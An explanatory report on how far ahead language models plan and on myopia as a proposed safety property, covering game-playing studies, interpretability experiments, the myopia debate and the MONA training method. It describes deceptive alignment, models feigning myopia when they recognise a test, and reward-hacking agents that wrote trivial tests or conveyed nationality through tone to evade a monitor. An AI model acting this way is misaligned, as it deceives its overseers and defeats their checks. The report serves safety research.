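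The study measures depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models, so a typical model considered its own move and sometimes the opponent's reply. Models that considered more moves won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. The number of alternatives a model considered for its next move predicted winning, but the study found no relationship between depth and win rate after controlling for that number.

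### How far ahead people look

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues estimated in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) that human players of the same game plan 4 to 6 plies ahead, and that this depth increases with skill. They couldn't observe what the players were thinking, so they fitted a tree-search model to the moves. Their result is an effective horizon, whereas the figure for language models counts what the models wrote down. A language model may consider replies without writing them, and the fitted model may count a person's good sense of position as search.

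The players had also practised for hours. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) studied how people approach unfamiliar games, using a collection of 121, and found that a shallow simulation of play explains their choices well. The paper's comparison model of an expert, built from the earlier four-in-a-row data, searches about five plies deep. Beginners may be a fairer comparison for a language model that has just read the rules.

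People also adjust their planning to the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, a planner with the minimum required depth best explained most of their initial plans. Measured depth therefore depends partly on the problem, and a player who looks only a few steps ahead in one game may be able to look further in another.

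### Which written moves affect the choice

A model can write out a deep search and then choose a move without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues fitted several choice models to the extracted trees. Each choice model scores a board with a formula, h, which adds points for pieces near the centre and for unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts points for the opponent's equivalent features.

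The full-tree model applies h at the end of each written branch and works backward, assuming that each player picks the best move for themselves. The myopic model applies h to the board straight after each candidate move and ignores everything the trace contains beyond that. The discount model blends the two:

V = (1 − w) × h + w × V(next),

where V(next) is the value after the best next move for whoever is to play. With w = 0 this is the myopic model, and with w = 1 it is the full-tree model.

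Suppose move A scores 5 at first but −2 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 3 at first and 2 after the best reply. The discount model values A at 5 − 7w and B at 3 − w, so it favours A if w is below one third and B if w is above. Chen and colleagues call w a discount factor, but it measures how much the written moves after the first contribute to the choice. It doesn't measure patience, because a win is worth the same whenever it comes.

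The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where the two disagreed, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted w was close to zero for every language model. With a more general formula in place of h, w was zero for ten of them and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. In tests on simulated players, the fitting method correctly identified both types for 12 of the 13 models.

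The word "myopic" is a little misleading here, because h can itself include foresight. A player whose h heavily penalises an opponent's open line of three will block it without writing out the winning reply. In the fits, the models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats also won more often.

The full-tree model may also be at a disadvantage because it compares some boards where the opponent has replied with others where the opponent has yet to move. About 70% of the moves in the hand-made trees were first moves, so many candidates had no written reply. A reply usually makes a player's position worse, so the comparison could count against the moves that a language model examined most closely, which are probably the ones it tends to choose.

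### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues then edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing only those paragraphs changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. Next they removed a branch (all the paragraphs about one candidate move) and restored parts of it. The table gives the share of turns on which the move changed, as a range over the three models.

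| Edit to the trace | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch removed | 32.0% to 60.2% | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| Paragraphs about the first move restored | 2.5% to 4.5% | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Paragraphs about the opponent's reply also restored | 2.1% to 3.7% | 0.0% to 1.7% |

The models used their written reasoning, since removing the branch of the chosen move often changed their choice. But restoring the deeper paragraphs reduced the share of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points. All three edits left out paragraphs that looked even further ahead or mixed several depths. Even so, the models kept their original move at least 96% of the time once the paragraphs about the first move and the opponent's reply were restored.

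This shows that the final choice hardly depends on the text of the deeper analysis. It is weaker evidence that the analysis had no effect when the model wrote it, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move may state a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead. Suppose a model playing Moser's game works through nine rounds of arithmetic, writes that its threshold is 0.85, and declines an offer of 0.76. Deleting the nine rounds but leaving the threshold would not change the decision, so by the reasoning used in the pruning experiment the model would look myopic, even though its decision takes all nine later offers into account.

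Chen and colleagues gave the models only 64 tokens (words or word fragments) to answer after each edit, which left no room to reconsider. A better test would change the deeper analysis and let the model rewrite everything after it. For example, in Moser's game, a tester could insert a wrong value in the second round and see whether the threshold and the choice change.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game and used different procedures to build the trees for people and language models. The results also cover only models with complete traces, all but one of which have openly available weights. One possible explanation they offer is that language models may be right to distrust their own predictions of boards many moves ahead, much as Jiang and colleagues found for planners with inaccurate models.

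### Reading the future from activations

A model might also plan without writing anything down. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for such plans with a method they call Tele-Lens. They trained small networks to predict, from a model's activations at one point in its reasoning, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. If the model had planned its whole route, these predictions should be accurate early in the reasoning. The study covered 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the same tasks.

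In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list, and it counted through the list in writing. For the specially trained model, Tele-Lens was 51% accurate after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and 97% accurate after the last one. On general knowledge questions, early activations contained a hint of the answer, but reading the answer from them was less accurate than having the model answer without reasoning.

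Tele-Lens usually had the right token among its top five guesses for the next two tokens, but it could predict further ahead only on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. It generally couldn't predict how long the reasoning would be. The counting task was only an apparent exception, because the length of the reasoning there depends on the length of the list, which the model can see.

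Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a myopic planning horizon, but the activations in the counting task show only that the model hadn't worked out the answer before counting. They don't show that it ignores the consequences of its choices. As in the running-sum test described earlier, the final total affects none of the steps before it, so even a perfect counter wouldn't need to compute it in advance.

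Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that trained predictors like these are unreliable because they can pick up information the model doesn't use. Their method instead compresses activations into a small set of codes and measures mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. It compares the codes for everything a model computes before it starts its answer with the codes for each token it later produces.

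The horizon varied with the task. In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. It stayed high for later points on the path in other small models that learned to find a path between two points in a network, where a wrong first step can lead to a dead end. On short paths, with two points between the start and the goal, the early activations held more information about the second point than the first. The researchers think the models may have worked backward from the goal.

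The path task also shows whether a model keeps track of alternatives. Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no points. On short paths, a model trained with standard next-token prediction was right 92% of the time and had about 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not take as about the decoy. On longer paths, its accuracy fell to 60% and the ratio fell to 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once was right 85% of the time on the longer paths, with a ratio of 1.82.

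The contrast between the two tasks fits the human results with gems. Models of the same design appeared to look only a short way ahead when the next token depended mostly on nearby ones, but far ahead when the task required it. However, mutual information doesn't show that a later point influenced an earlier choice, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

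To show that a model plans, researchers need to change the plan and observe the effect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a seven-word second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activation that stand for those words) were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

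When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it to fit. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same intervention at other positions had no effect. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

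Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would fail the second condition, although one could predict its next ten numbers from its activations. The second condition is closer to the planning horizon in a stopping task, which includes only future steps that affect the present choice.

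In the simplest test, a model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" rather than "a", it has to anticipate the word "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

Rhymes were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen activated a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time. To test whether these models had written the second line to fit the new rhyme, the researchers removed the line's last word and had the models complete it again. The models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after this line than after the original second line. They had therefore planned the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but showed little sign of choosing the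 words before it to fit (backward planning).

Several other studies disagree about how large a model must be to plan rhymes:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of rhyme planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.
- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break only in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.
- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) finds no rhyme plan there in small open models, even after 8,640 composed lines. Changing the activations at the line break almost completely determined the next word, but the effect had vanished six words later.

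Part of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. Information about a rhyme can be present in the activations without controlling the line, and a plan could take a form that one method misses. *Planning or Improvisation?* therefore describes the earlier result as "not recovered" in small models rather than refuted.

### Explicit lookahead as a cure

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning makes agents greedy. In their account, such an agent scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one. They prove that the loss from this can be arbitrarily large, because one attractive first step can rule out the best outcome. Keeping several partial plans, as beam search does, doesn't solve the problem if the agent still ranks them by the same local scores.

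They tested this on questions that require following several links through a database of facts. The facts given to each agent always included a path to the answer. The researchers compared greedy choice and beam search with a short simulation of what would follow each action. They also tested their own method, FLARE, which simulates many routes, usually three steps deep, and uses the results to revise its estimate of how good each first action is. It then takes one action and plans again.

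The table combines results for several models and agent programs. A trap is an action that looks best at the first step but leads to a poor outcome. The accuracy figures are for CWQ, one of the three question sets.

| Strategy | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
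| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

When the researchers forced a correct first action, the strategies performed equally well, so most of the difference came from the first decision. Lookahead could also make up for a weaker model. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B beat a greedy GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other. FLARE's remaining errors came mainly from searching too little or stopping at the wrong time, so looking ahead over routes did not solve the problem of when to stop.

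These results show that explicit lookahead helps a greedy agent. But the researchers designed the baseline to pick the highest local score, so the results don't show that a model reasoning in its own way is greedy. Greedy choice can also be optimal if the scores already reflect future rewards. In Moser's game, for example, an agent that knows the continuation value can choose optimally just by comparing it with the current offer.

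In another experiment, adding FLARE to a standard agent raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8% in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents complete tasks through a series of actions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but used no separate search program, reached 77.4%, so training had apparently taught it much of what FLARE calculates during the task.

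### What each method calls a step

These horizons use different units, so a figure from one study can't simply replace a figure from another.

| Study | One step | Evidence | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A move by one player | Written reasoning and final move | 1.78 moves written on average, with little weight on any after the first |
| Xu and colleagues | A token, or one item counted | Predictions from activations | Mostly the next two tokens |
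| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | A token | Shared information in activations | Fades within ten tokens in the grammar, but lasts through the path |
| Lindsey and colleagues | A word | Changes to activations | Seven words in the "rabbit" line |
| Wang and colleagues | An action | Choices and outcomes | Set by the researchers for each strategy |

A model can plan only a few tokens ahead and still plan many actions ahead. If it plans two tokens ahead as it writes, it could still work through all nine rounds of Moser's game in writing, since each line of arithmetic depends only on the line before, and its decision about the first offer would then reflect the whole game. Conversely, Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme seven words early and still accept the first acceptable product in a shop, because planning a rhyme has little in common with deciding when to stop shopping.

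The rhyme result and Tele-Lens therefore conflict less than they seem to. Knowing a rhyme early helps the model write because the rhyme constrains the whole line, whereas knowing the result of a count early doesn't help with the counting. Both findings are consistent with the path-finding result, where information about later steps appeared in a task that needed it. The disagreement about rhymes in small models is more substantial, because those studies examined the same behaviour.

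The four-in-a-row results are the closest to a stopping task because the steps and the choices are both actions. They are also a reason not to treat a long written search as proof of foresight. If a model writes out all of Moser's game but its choices fit a horizon of one, the choices better predict how it will act.

### Newer models

None of these studies examined a frontier model from late 2026. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 models and versions of GPT-4o, the rhyme study used a model from 2024, and the four-in-a-row tournament used models from 2025 or earlier. The specific lookahead depths are therefore probably out of date. Hanna and Ameisen found that internal planning increased with model size, and more reasoning effort produced larger search trees in GPT-OSS-120B, so newer models may well look further ahead.

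It is harder to predict whether models still give little weight to the deeper moves they write down. With the more general scoring formula, GPT-OSS-120B's weight on later moves (w) fell from 0.44 at medium reasoning effort to 0.21 at high effort. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning, because a model trained this way has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices.

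Outside researchers may be unable to repeat the most informative tests on these models, because developers of closed models usually publish only summaries of the models' reasoning and don't release the weights. The developers could run the tests themselves, as Anthropic did with rhymes. Outside researchers can still use board positions in which the best move at a search depth of one is worse than the best move at a depth of three. Choosing the better move would show that the model had either looked far enough ahead or learned to recognise the position, even if the researchers can't see its reasoning. Offers placed between two thresholds in Moser's game provide the same kind of test.

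## Myopia as a proposed safety property

A short planning horizon is a handicap in a stopping task, but some safety researchers, as mentioned earlier, see myopia as a way to prevent deception. (The word can also describe a fault. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), "alignment myopia" means training AI on ratings of immediate satisfaction and neglecting people's long-term welfare.)

### The case for myopia

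The proposal is mainly a response to deceptive alignment. According to *AI Deception* (2025), this can happen when training gives a model the wrong goal and the model is intelligent enough, and knows enough about its situation, to hide that goal. The model behaves as its developers want during training and testing so that it can pursue its own goal after deployment.

A deceptive model gives something up now for a later benefit, which an agent that ignores later consequences would have no reason to do. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) illustrates this with a one-button game. Pressing the button gives the agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it resembles the deceptive model, because it forgoes a reward now to do better later. Xu and Hubinger therefore want agents that reliably press the button.

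If the agent multiplies the next episode's rewards by a factor g, pressing is worth 1 − 10g, so it presses whenever g is below 0.1. If the later loss were 1,000 points instead of 10, g would have to be below 0.001. A deceptive model might expect to gain a great deal from deployment, so a low discount factor offers little protection unless it is zero.

Hubinger built a larger plan around this idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), where he suggested aiming for an agent that "only cares about its next action". Developers would need tools to tell whether a model is myopic in this way. They would use the tools early in training, before the model is capable of deception, and then make sure it stays myopic as training continues. Once they knew that the model wasn't pretending, ordinary tests could find its remaining faults. Hubinger guessed that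 the tools would be the hardest part of the plan, even though they would never have to catch a model that was already deceptive.

Myopia would not remove other dangers. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that tries to imitate people, sees someone buy paperclips, and wrongly concludes that it should turn everything into paperclips. A myopic agent that seeks its supervisor's approval would also have an incentive to alter the supervisor's brain chemistry if doing so brought immediate approval.

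### Versions of myopia

Xu and Hubinger define one kind of myopic agent as having a time discount rate of zero. They mean a discount factor of g = 0, so the agent gives no weight to later rewards. In economics, a discount rate of zero would mean perfect patience. The definition also needs a unit of time, which separates per-step from per-episode myopia.

Whether a model needs per-step or per-episode myopia depends on the safety proposal. In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model predicts what a person will end up believing about a question, and a second model earns reward for arguments that change the prediction. The second model needs per-step myopia, because if it counted later rewards it might release its information a little at a time to earn more in total. In a related proposal called debate, two models argue before a human judge, and per-episode myopia is enough.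 Without it, a debater that cared about later debates might behave well throughout training in order to defect after deployment.

Hubinger expected per-step myopia to be easier to verify than per-episode myopia, because an inspector would only have to check whether the model plans over several steps, not whether its plans extend past the end of the episode. But this advantage depends on what counts as a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans several words ahead when it writes some of its rhymes, so it would fail the check if each word is a step, but it might pass if each reply is a step.

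A training signal can also be myopic, meaning that it rewards each step or episode only for what happens within it. Xu and Hubinger stress that such training might make the agent's reasoning myopic but doesn't guarantee it.

An agent can have a myopic goal and still reason far ahead. For example, someone hired to name the strongest next move in a chess game has to look many moves ahead but doesn't need to care who wins. Hubinger's plan requires a myopic goal, which an agent with a short planning horizon may or may not have.

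### Language-model training

Language models seem like natural candidates for myopia because developers first train them to predict the next token of existing text. The 2023 blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this training is myopic in one sense but not in two others.

Next-token training rewards lookahead even though it scores one token at a time. For example, working out how the opponent might reply helps a model predict the next move in a chess game.

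Training optimises a model's predictions jointly. As the model processes a token, it computes values that it can reuse when it predicts later tokens, and training adjusts these computations to improve all the predictions that use them. A model with limited capacity can therefore predict the next token slightly worse to predict later tokens better.

Researchers can remove this incentive by blocking the part of the training signal that runs back from later tokens to earlier computations. The post describes informal experiments with four ordinary models and four modified this way, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The change did little harm to the smallest model but more to larger ones. Later experiments with the same technique found clear evidence that models prepare for later tokens in an artificial task. In ordinary text, the computations that helped with later tokens seemed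 mostly to be ones the model needed for the current token anyway, although preparation specifically for later tokens increased with model size.

The training is myopic in that it is "consequence-blind". The training text already exists, so a model's predictions can't change what comes next, and training doesn't reward a prediction for making later text easier to predict.

In a toy example from a comment on the post, one part of a model summarises a text, a second part uses the summary to predict the next item, and a third uses the summary and the true next item to predict the item after that. To add some numbers, suppose the summary has room for only one of two facts. One fact would raise accuracy on the next item from 50% to 60%, and the other would raise accuracy on the item after that from 50% to 90%. Training makes the summary keep the second fact, which gives up accuracy on the next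 item for greater accuracy on the later one. But training doesn't reward distorting the guess about the next item, because the third part receives the true item and never the guess. If the third part received the guess instead, training would reward guesses that made the later item easier to predict.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this safeguard. When developers reward a model for the final result of its reasoning or actions, each token it writes affects what follows, and training favours tokens that lead to later reward. Developers now train many agents this way. This training does not encourage per-step myopia, but per-episode myopia remains possible because the reward covers only one episode.

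### The dispute over foresight

A consequence-blind model that predicts what an ambitious person would write may still produce ambitious plans. The main dispute in the comments on Hubinger's 2021 post was whether such a model would be safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that important work requires planning far ahead. His example was designing a system of molecular machines whose effects unfold over hours and days. He argued that if an AI reliably produces designs that achieve distant results, something in it must have reasoned about those results, even if its components are short-sighted.

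Hubinger agreed that the agent has to reason about distant results but denied that it has to pursue them. It could aim only to produce the answer that some trustworthy process would give. His example is HCH, in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The agent would have to predict HCH's long-term reasoning, but only to match its answer.

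A commenter called dxu replied that this only moves the problem. An accurate imitation of a deceptive process would also deceive people, and an imitation too crude to copy the deception would probably be too crude to copy the useful foresight. In response, Hubinger proposed imitating a process that doesn't deceive but is too slow to run directly. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work in practice, because real imitations would be imperfect and become dangerous when scaled up to do large amounts of work.

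Another commenter, TekhneMakre, distinguished myopia in training, objectives, behaviour, thought and values. TekhneMakre argued that an agent whose behaviour achieves distant results will normally think about them, that thinking about them will normally lead it to value some of them, and that valuing them will almost certainly make it deceptive. Hubinger accepted that an agent able to reason about distant results would tend to acquire long-term values by default, but did not accept that it had to. He also told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that training a model simply to imitate HCH would most likely give it the wrong goal.

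The two sides therefore disagree more about whether developers could find and keep a myopic model than about what ordinary training would produce. Whether developers could do so depends on the verification tools in Hubinger's plan. Even the rhyme experiments described earlier may have missed some plans, and checking a model's goals would presumably be harder than detecting planned rhymes.

### A myopic signal from a far-sighted supervisor

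Even a myopic training signal may depend on long-term predictions, because someone has to judge whether an action is good before its results are known. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) credits this objection to Ngo.

Suppose a supervisor scores each decision in Moser's game immediately, and an agent with g = 0 maximises only the score for its present decision. To teach good play, the supervisor scores accepting an offer at its value and declining at the continuation value, which is 0.850 with nine offers to come. The agent then plays perfectly. It may even learn to plan over the remaining offers, since this is one way to predict the supervisor's score.

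The conversion also works in reverse. If M(s, a) is the score for taking action a in situation s, a far-sighted agent has the same best choices when its reward is

M(s, a) − g × (the highest score available in the next situation).

In Moser's game with g = 1, this reward averages zero when the agent declines and equals the offer when it accepts, so its best policy is the same as in the original game. Myopic and far-sighted training can therefore reward the same behaviour, and a myopic signal doesn't by itself discourage planning.

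It also makes the supervisor's job harder. Judging a move in Go before the result is known takes much more skill than seeing who won. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts another example from Ngo, in which an agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve, while one who doesn't read it can't judge the plan as well.

Supporters of myopic training reply that the mistakes people make when approving actions are less dangerous than those they make when defining rewards. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game exploited its reward by going in circles, which a person judging each move would not have approved. This seems a better reason for myopic training than the hope that it will produce myopic reasoning. The training method MONA uses this kind of approval.

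### How long-term aims could return

*Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical AI that receives a reward at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. The AI might still acquire a long-term goal, because "maximise stamps" is simpler than "maximise stamps until 11:59 tonight" and training may favour simpler goals.

Training could also favour long-term aims if the AI has a goal its developers didn't intend. Suppose an AI is rewarded each day for collecting stamps of any colour, but wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up the other stamps and scores badly. An AI that also cares about blue stamps in the future may collect every colour during training so that its developers don't change its goal. It then scores better, so a daily reward could select for long-term aims and deception together.

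This account is speculative. According to a comment on *Non-myopia stories*, many people would expect myopia by default because nothing rewards the model for what happens after the episode. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, whether episodes are long or short. If he is right, training agents for week-long jobs would weaken the case for expecting myopia by default.

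Even an agent with a myopic goal might decline to press Xu and Hubinger's button if the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it. If they all press, each one after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points, whereas each gets 0 if none press. An agent might treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did, and refrain because this suggests that its predecessor also refrained and that it has escaped the penalty.

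Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. In another version, a press takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step should not press, even though it cares only about its own reward. Likewise, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively even if it cares only about the present.

Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which agents never cooperate for such reasons and never doubt where they are. Causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice would bring about, comes close. But an agent that follows it would have reason to modify itself to cooperate, because agents that cooperate do better in many situations. According to a later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*, reinforcement learning would normally train reward-seeking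 agents out of this cooperation if it reinforces individual actions, but selecting whole agents might encourage them to cooperate.

### Earlier tests of myopia

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already tested the effect of selecting whole agents. In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current move and its previous one.

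| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent with g = 0 should always defect. Agents trained with g = 0 by a standard method did so. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but the procedure tended to copy agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

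Q-learning also failed the test, without any selection between agents. In three of five runs with g = 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates each action's average reward. Because the agent usually repeated its previous move, it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −0.5, which made cooperating look better than it was. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that an agent looks ahead, since this one was misled by a correlation.

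Passing doesn't prove that g is zero either. Cooperating is worthwhile only if g is above 0.5, so a far-sighted agent with g = 0.4 would pass. If the immediate loss from cooperating were reduced to 0.1, this threshold would fall to 0.1.

Krueger and colleagues restored defection in most cases by moving the agents between copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. This didn't work well in a simulated news service, where a program could make users' clicks easier to predict by changing their interests. They treat each round as a time step, but the design would test per-episode myopia if each round were a separate episode.

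A 2022 experiment looked for non-myopic behaviour in language models. It used over 1,000 prompts that told a model to choose between two answers with equal probability, as if tossing a coin. Answer A might contain insults and falsehoods, while answer B was harmless. Three of the four OpenAI InstructGPT models tested leaned noticeably towards the harmless answer, unlike the GPT-3 models they were based on.

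The researchers measured only the probability of the first token, "A" or "B". They thought that a preference for "B" meant the model was anticipating the text it would have to write afterwards. They then realised that a model could avoid "A" because that letter stood next to insults in the prompt. So they planned to compare prompts that required the model to repeat the whole answer with prompts that required only the letter. A stronger preference for "B" when the model had to repeat the whole answer would suggest that the later text affected its choice.

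Commenters disagreed about whether even this would show non-myopia. One pointed out that a model imitating a polite assistant would avoid "A" simply by correctly predicting what such an assistant would write. The researchers replied that the answer depended on whether training had scored single tokens or whole answers. Another commenter cited GPT-3 choosing "a" before "tiger", which requires some idea of the next word. The researchers accepted that this was lookahead but still called it myopic, because the model looks ahead only to predict the current token. The dispute was partly about the word "myopic", which one side applied to the model's reasoning and the other to what training had optimised it for.

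### Matching versions to measures

Each version of myopia needs its own kind of evidence.

| Version | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Per-step myopia | Choices in a stopping task within one episode |
| Per-episode myopia | Choices that affect a later episode |
| Myopic training signal | The training set-up, including any selection between whole agents |
| Myopic reasoning | Reasoning traces and activations |
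| Goal limited to the next action | Inspection of the goal itself, since a perfect imitator of a far-sighted planner makes the same choices as the planner |

An agent with per-step myopia accepts any first offer in Moser's game, so declining one is evidence against this kind of myopia, unless training has attached an immediate reward to declining. The game can't test for per-episode myopia, because when nothing carries over to the next episode, an agent that cares about later episodes plays exactly like one that doesn't.

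The following two-episode task, devised for this report, would distinguish them. Each episode has two offers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent cannot return to an offer it has declined. If the agent declines the first offer of episode one, both offers in episode two rise by a bonus b. This adds exactly b to the payoff of episode two, whichever offer the agent accepts.

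Let w be the weight that the agent gives to the next episode's payoff, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. If a patient agent declines the first offer, it can expect 0.5 from the second offer and values the bonus at w × b. Its threshold for the first offer is therefore

t = 0.5 + w × b.

As a control, the tester runs the same game but gives the bonus whatever the agent does.

| Agent | Threshold in the control | Threshold when declining earns a bonus of 0.4 |
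|---|---|---|
| Per-step myopia | 0 | 0 |
| Per-episode myopia (w = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half weight on the next episode (w = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Full weight on the next episode (w = 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The difference between an agent's two thresholds, divided by b, gives w. Impatience within the episode or a general bias towards accepting would shift both thresholds equally, so neither would affect the estimate.

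Even a small weight on the next episode matters because the later benefit from deception could be large. With a bonus of 0.4, an agent with w = 0.05 has a threshold of 0.52. If its decisions vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, distinguishing it from an agent with w = 0 takes about 105 well-chosen decisions. A bonus of 4 raises its threshold to 0.70, and a tester can then distinguish the two correctly about 98% of the time from the response to a single offer of 0.60. A tester could start with a large bonus to detect whether an agent gives the next episode any weight, then reduce the bonus to measure larger weights.

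With a language model, each episode should be a separate conversation, because a model that sees both episodes in one conversation may treat them as a single task. The tester should tell the model that only the present episode's score counts, since it might otherwise decline for the sake of a user who would want the highest total. The tester should also say that this is the first episode, so that the model can't expect a bonus from an earlier copy's choice. In a second set of runs, the tester can tell the model that the total counts. If the model still accepts a 0.70 when the bonus is 0.4, it may not have understood the bonus.

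Declining the 0.70 when only the present episode counts is fairly strong evidence against per-episode myopia. Accepting it is weaker evidence for myopia, because a model with long-term aims could recognise the test and give up the bonus to appear myopic.

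## Short-horizon training and what a stopping test would show of it

Developers can try to make an agent myopic through its training signal. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a Google DeepMind training method that gives an agent no credit for later rewards and relies on an overseer for foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes an early action that earns little by itself but sets up a high reward later, in a way its designers would not want.

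### How MONA assigns credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest average value of

R(0) + g × R(1) + g² × R(2) + ...,

where R(0) is the reward for the present step, R(1) is the reward for the next step, and so on to the end of the episode. An action can therefore earn credit for a gain many steps later, even if nobody understands how it led there. MONA keeps only the first term and adds an approval score A:

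R(0) + A.

A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research team, and can think as far ahead as necessary, but must not wait to see what the action leads to. To train a language model this way, the researchers split each recorded run into one-step episodes and applied a standard training update.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call ordinary foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and the overseer's foresight "foresight-via-reward". An agent with only foresight-via-reward can still learn long plans, but training rewards each step only if the overseer could see its purpose in advance.

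"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent still gains by making a bad action look good to the overseer, so MONA does not address single-step hacks. Developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, such as one turn of a conversation.

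### Three experiments

In the main experiments, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. They differed only in whether training credited earlier steps for later rewards.

In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for the share of tests its program passed. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on better tests that the researchers had held back. (The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

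In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They also used a monitor to penalise summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without setting off the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described an applicant's finances more negatively when the researchers changed only the nationality, from Welsh to English. The MONA agent was right about 70% of the time, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

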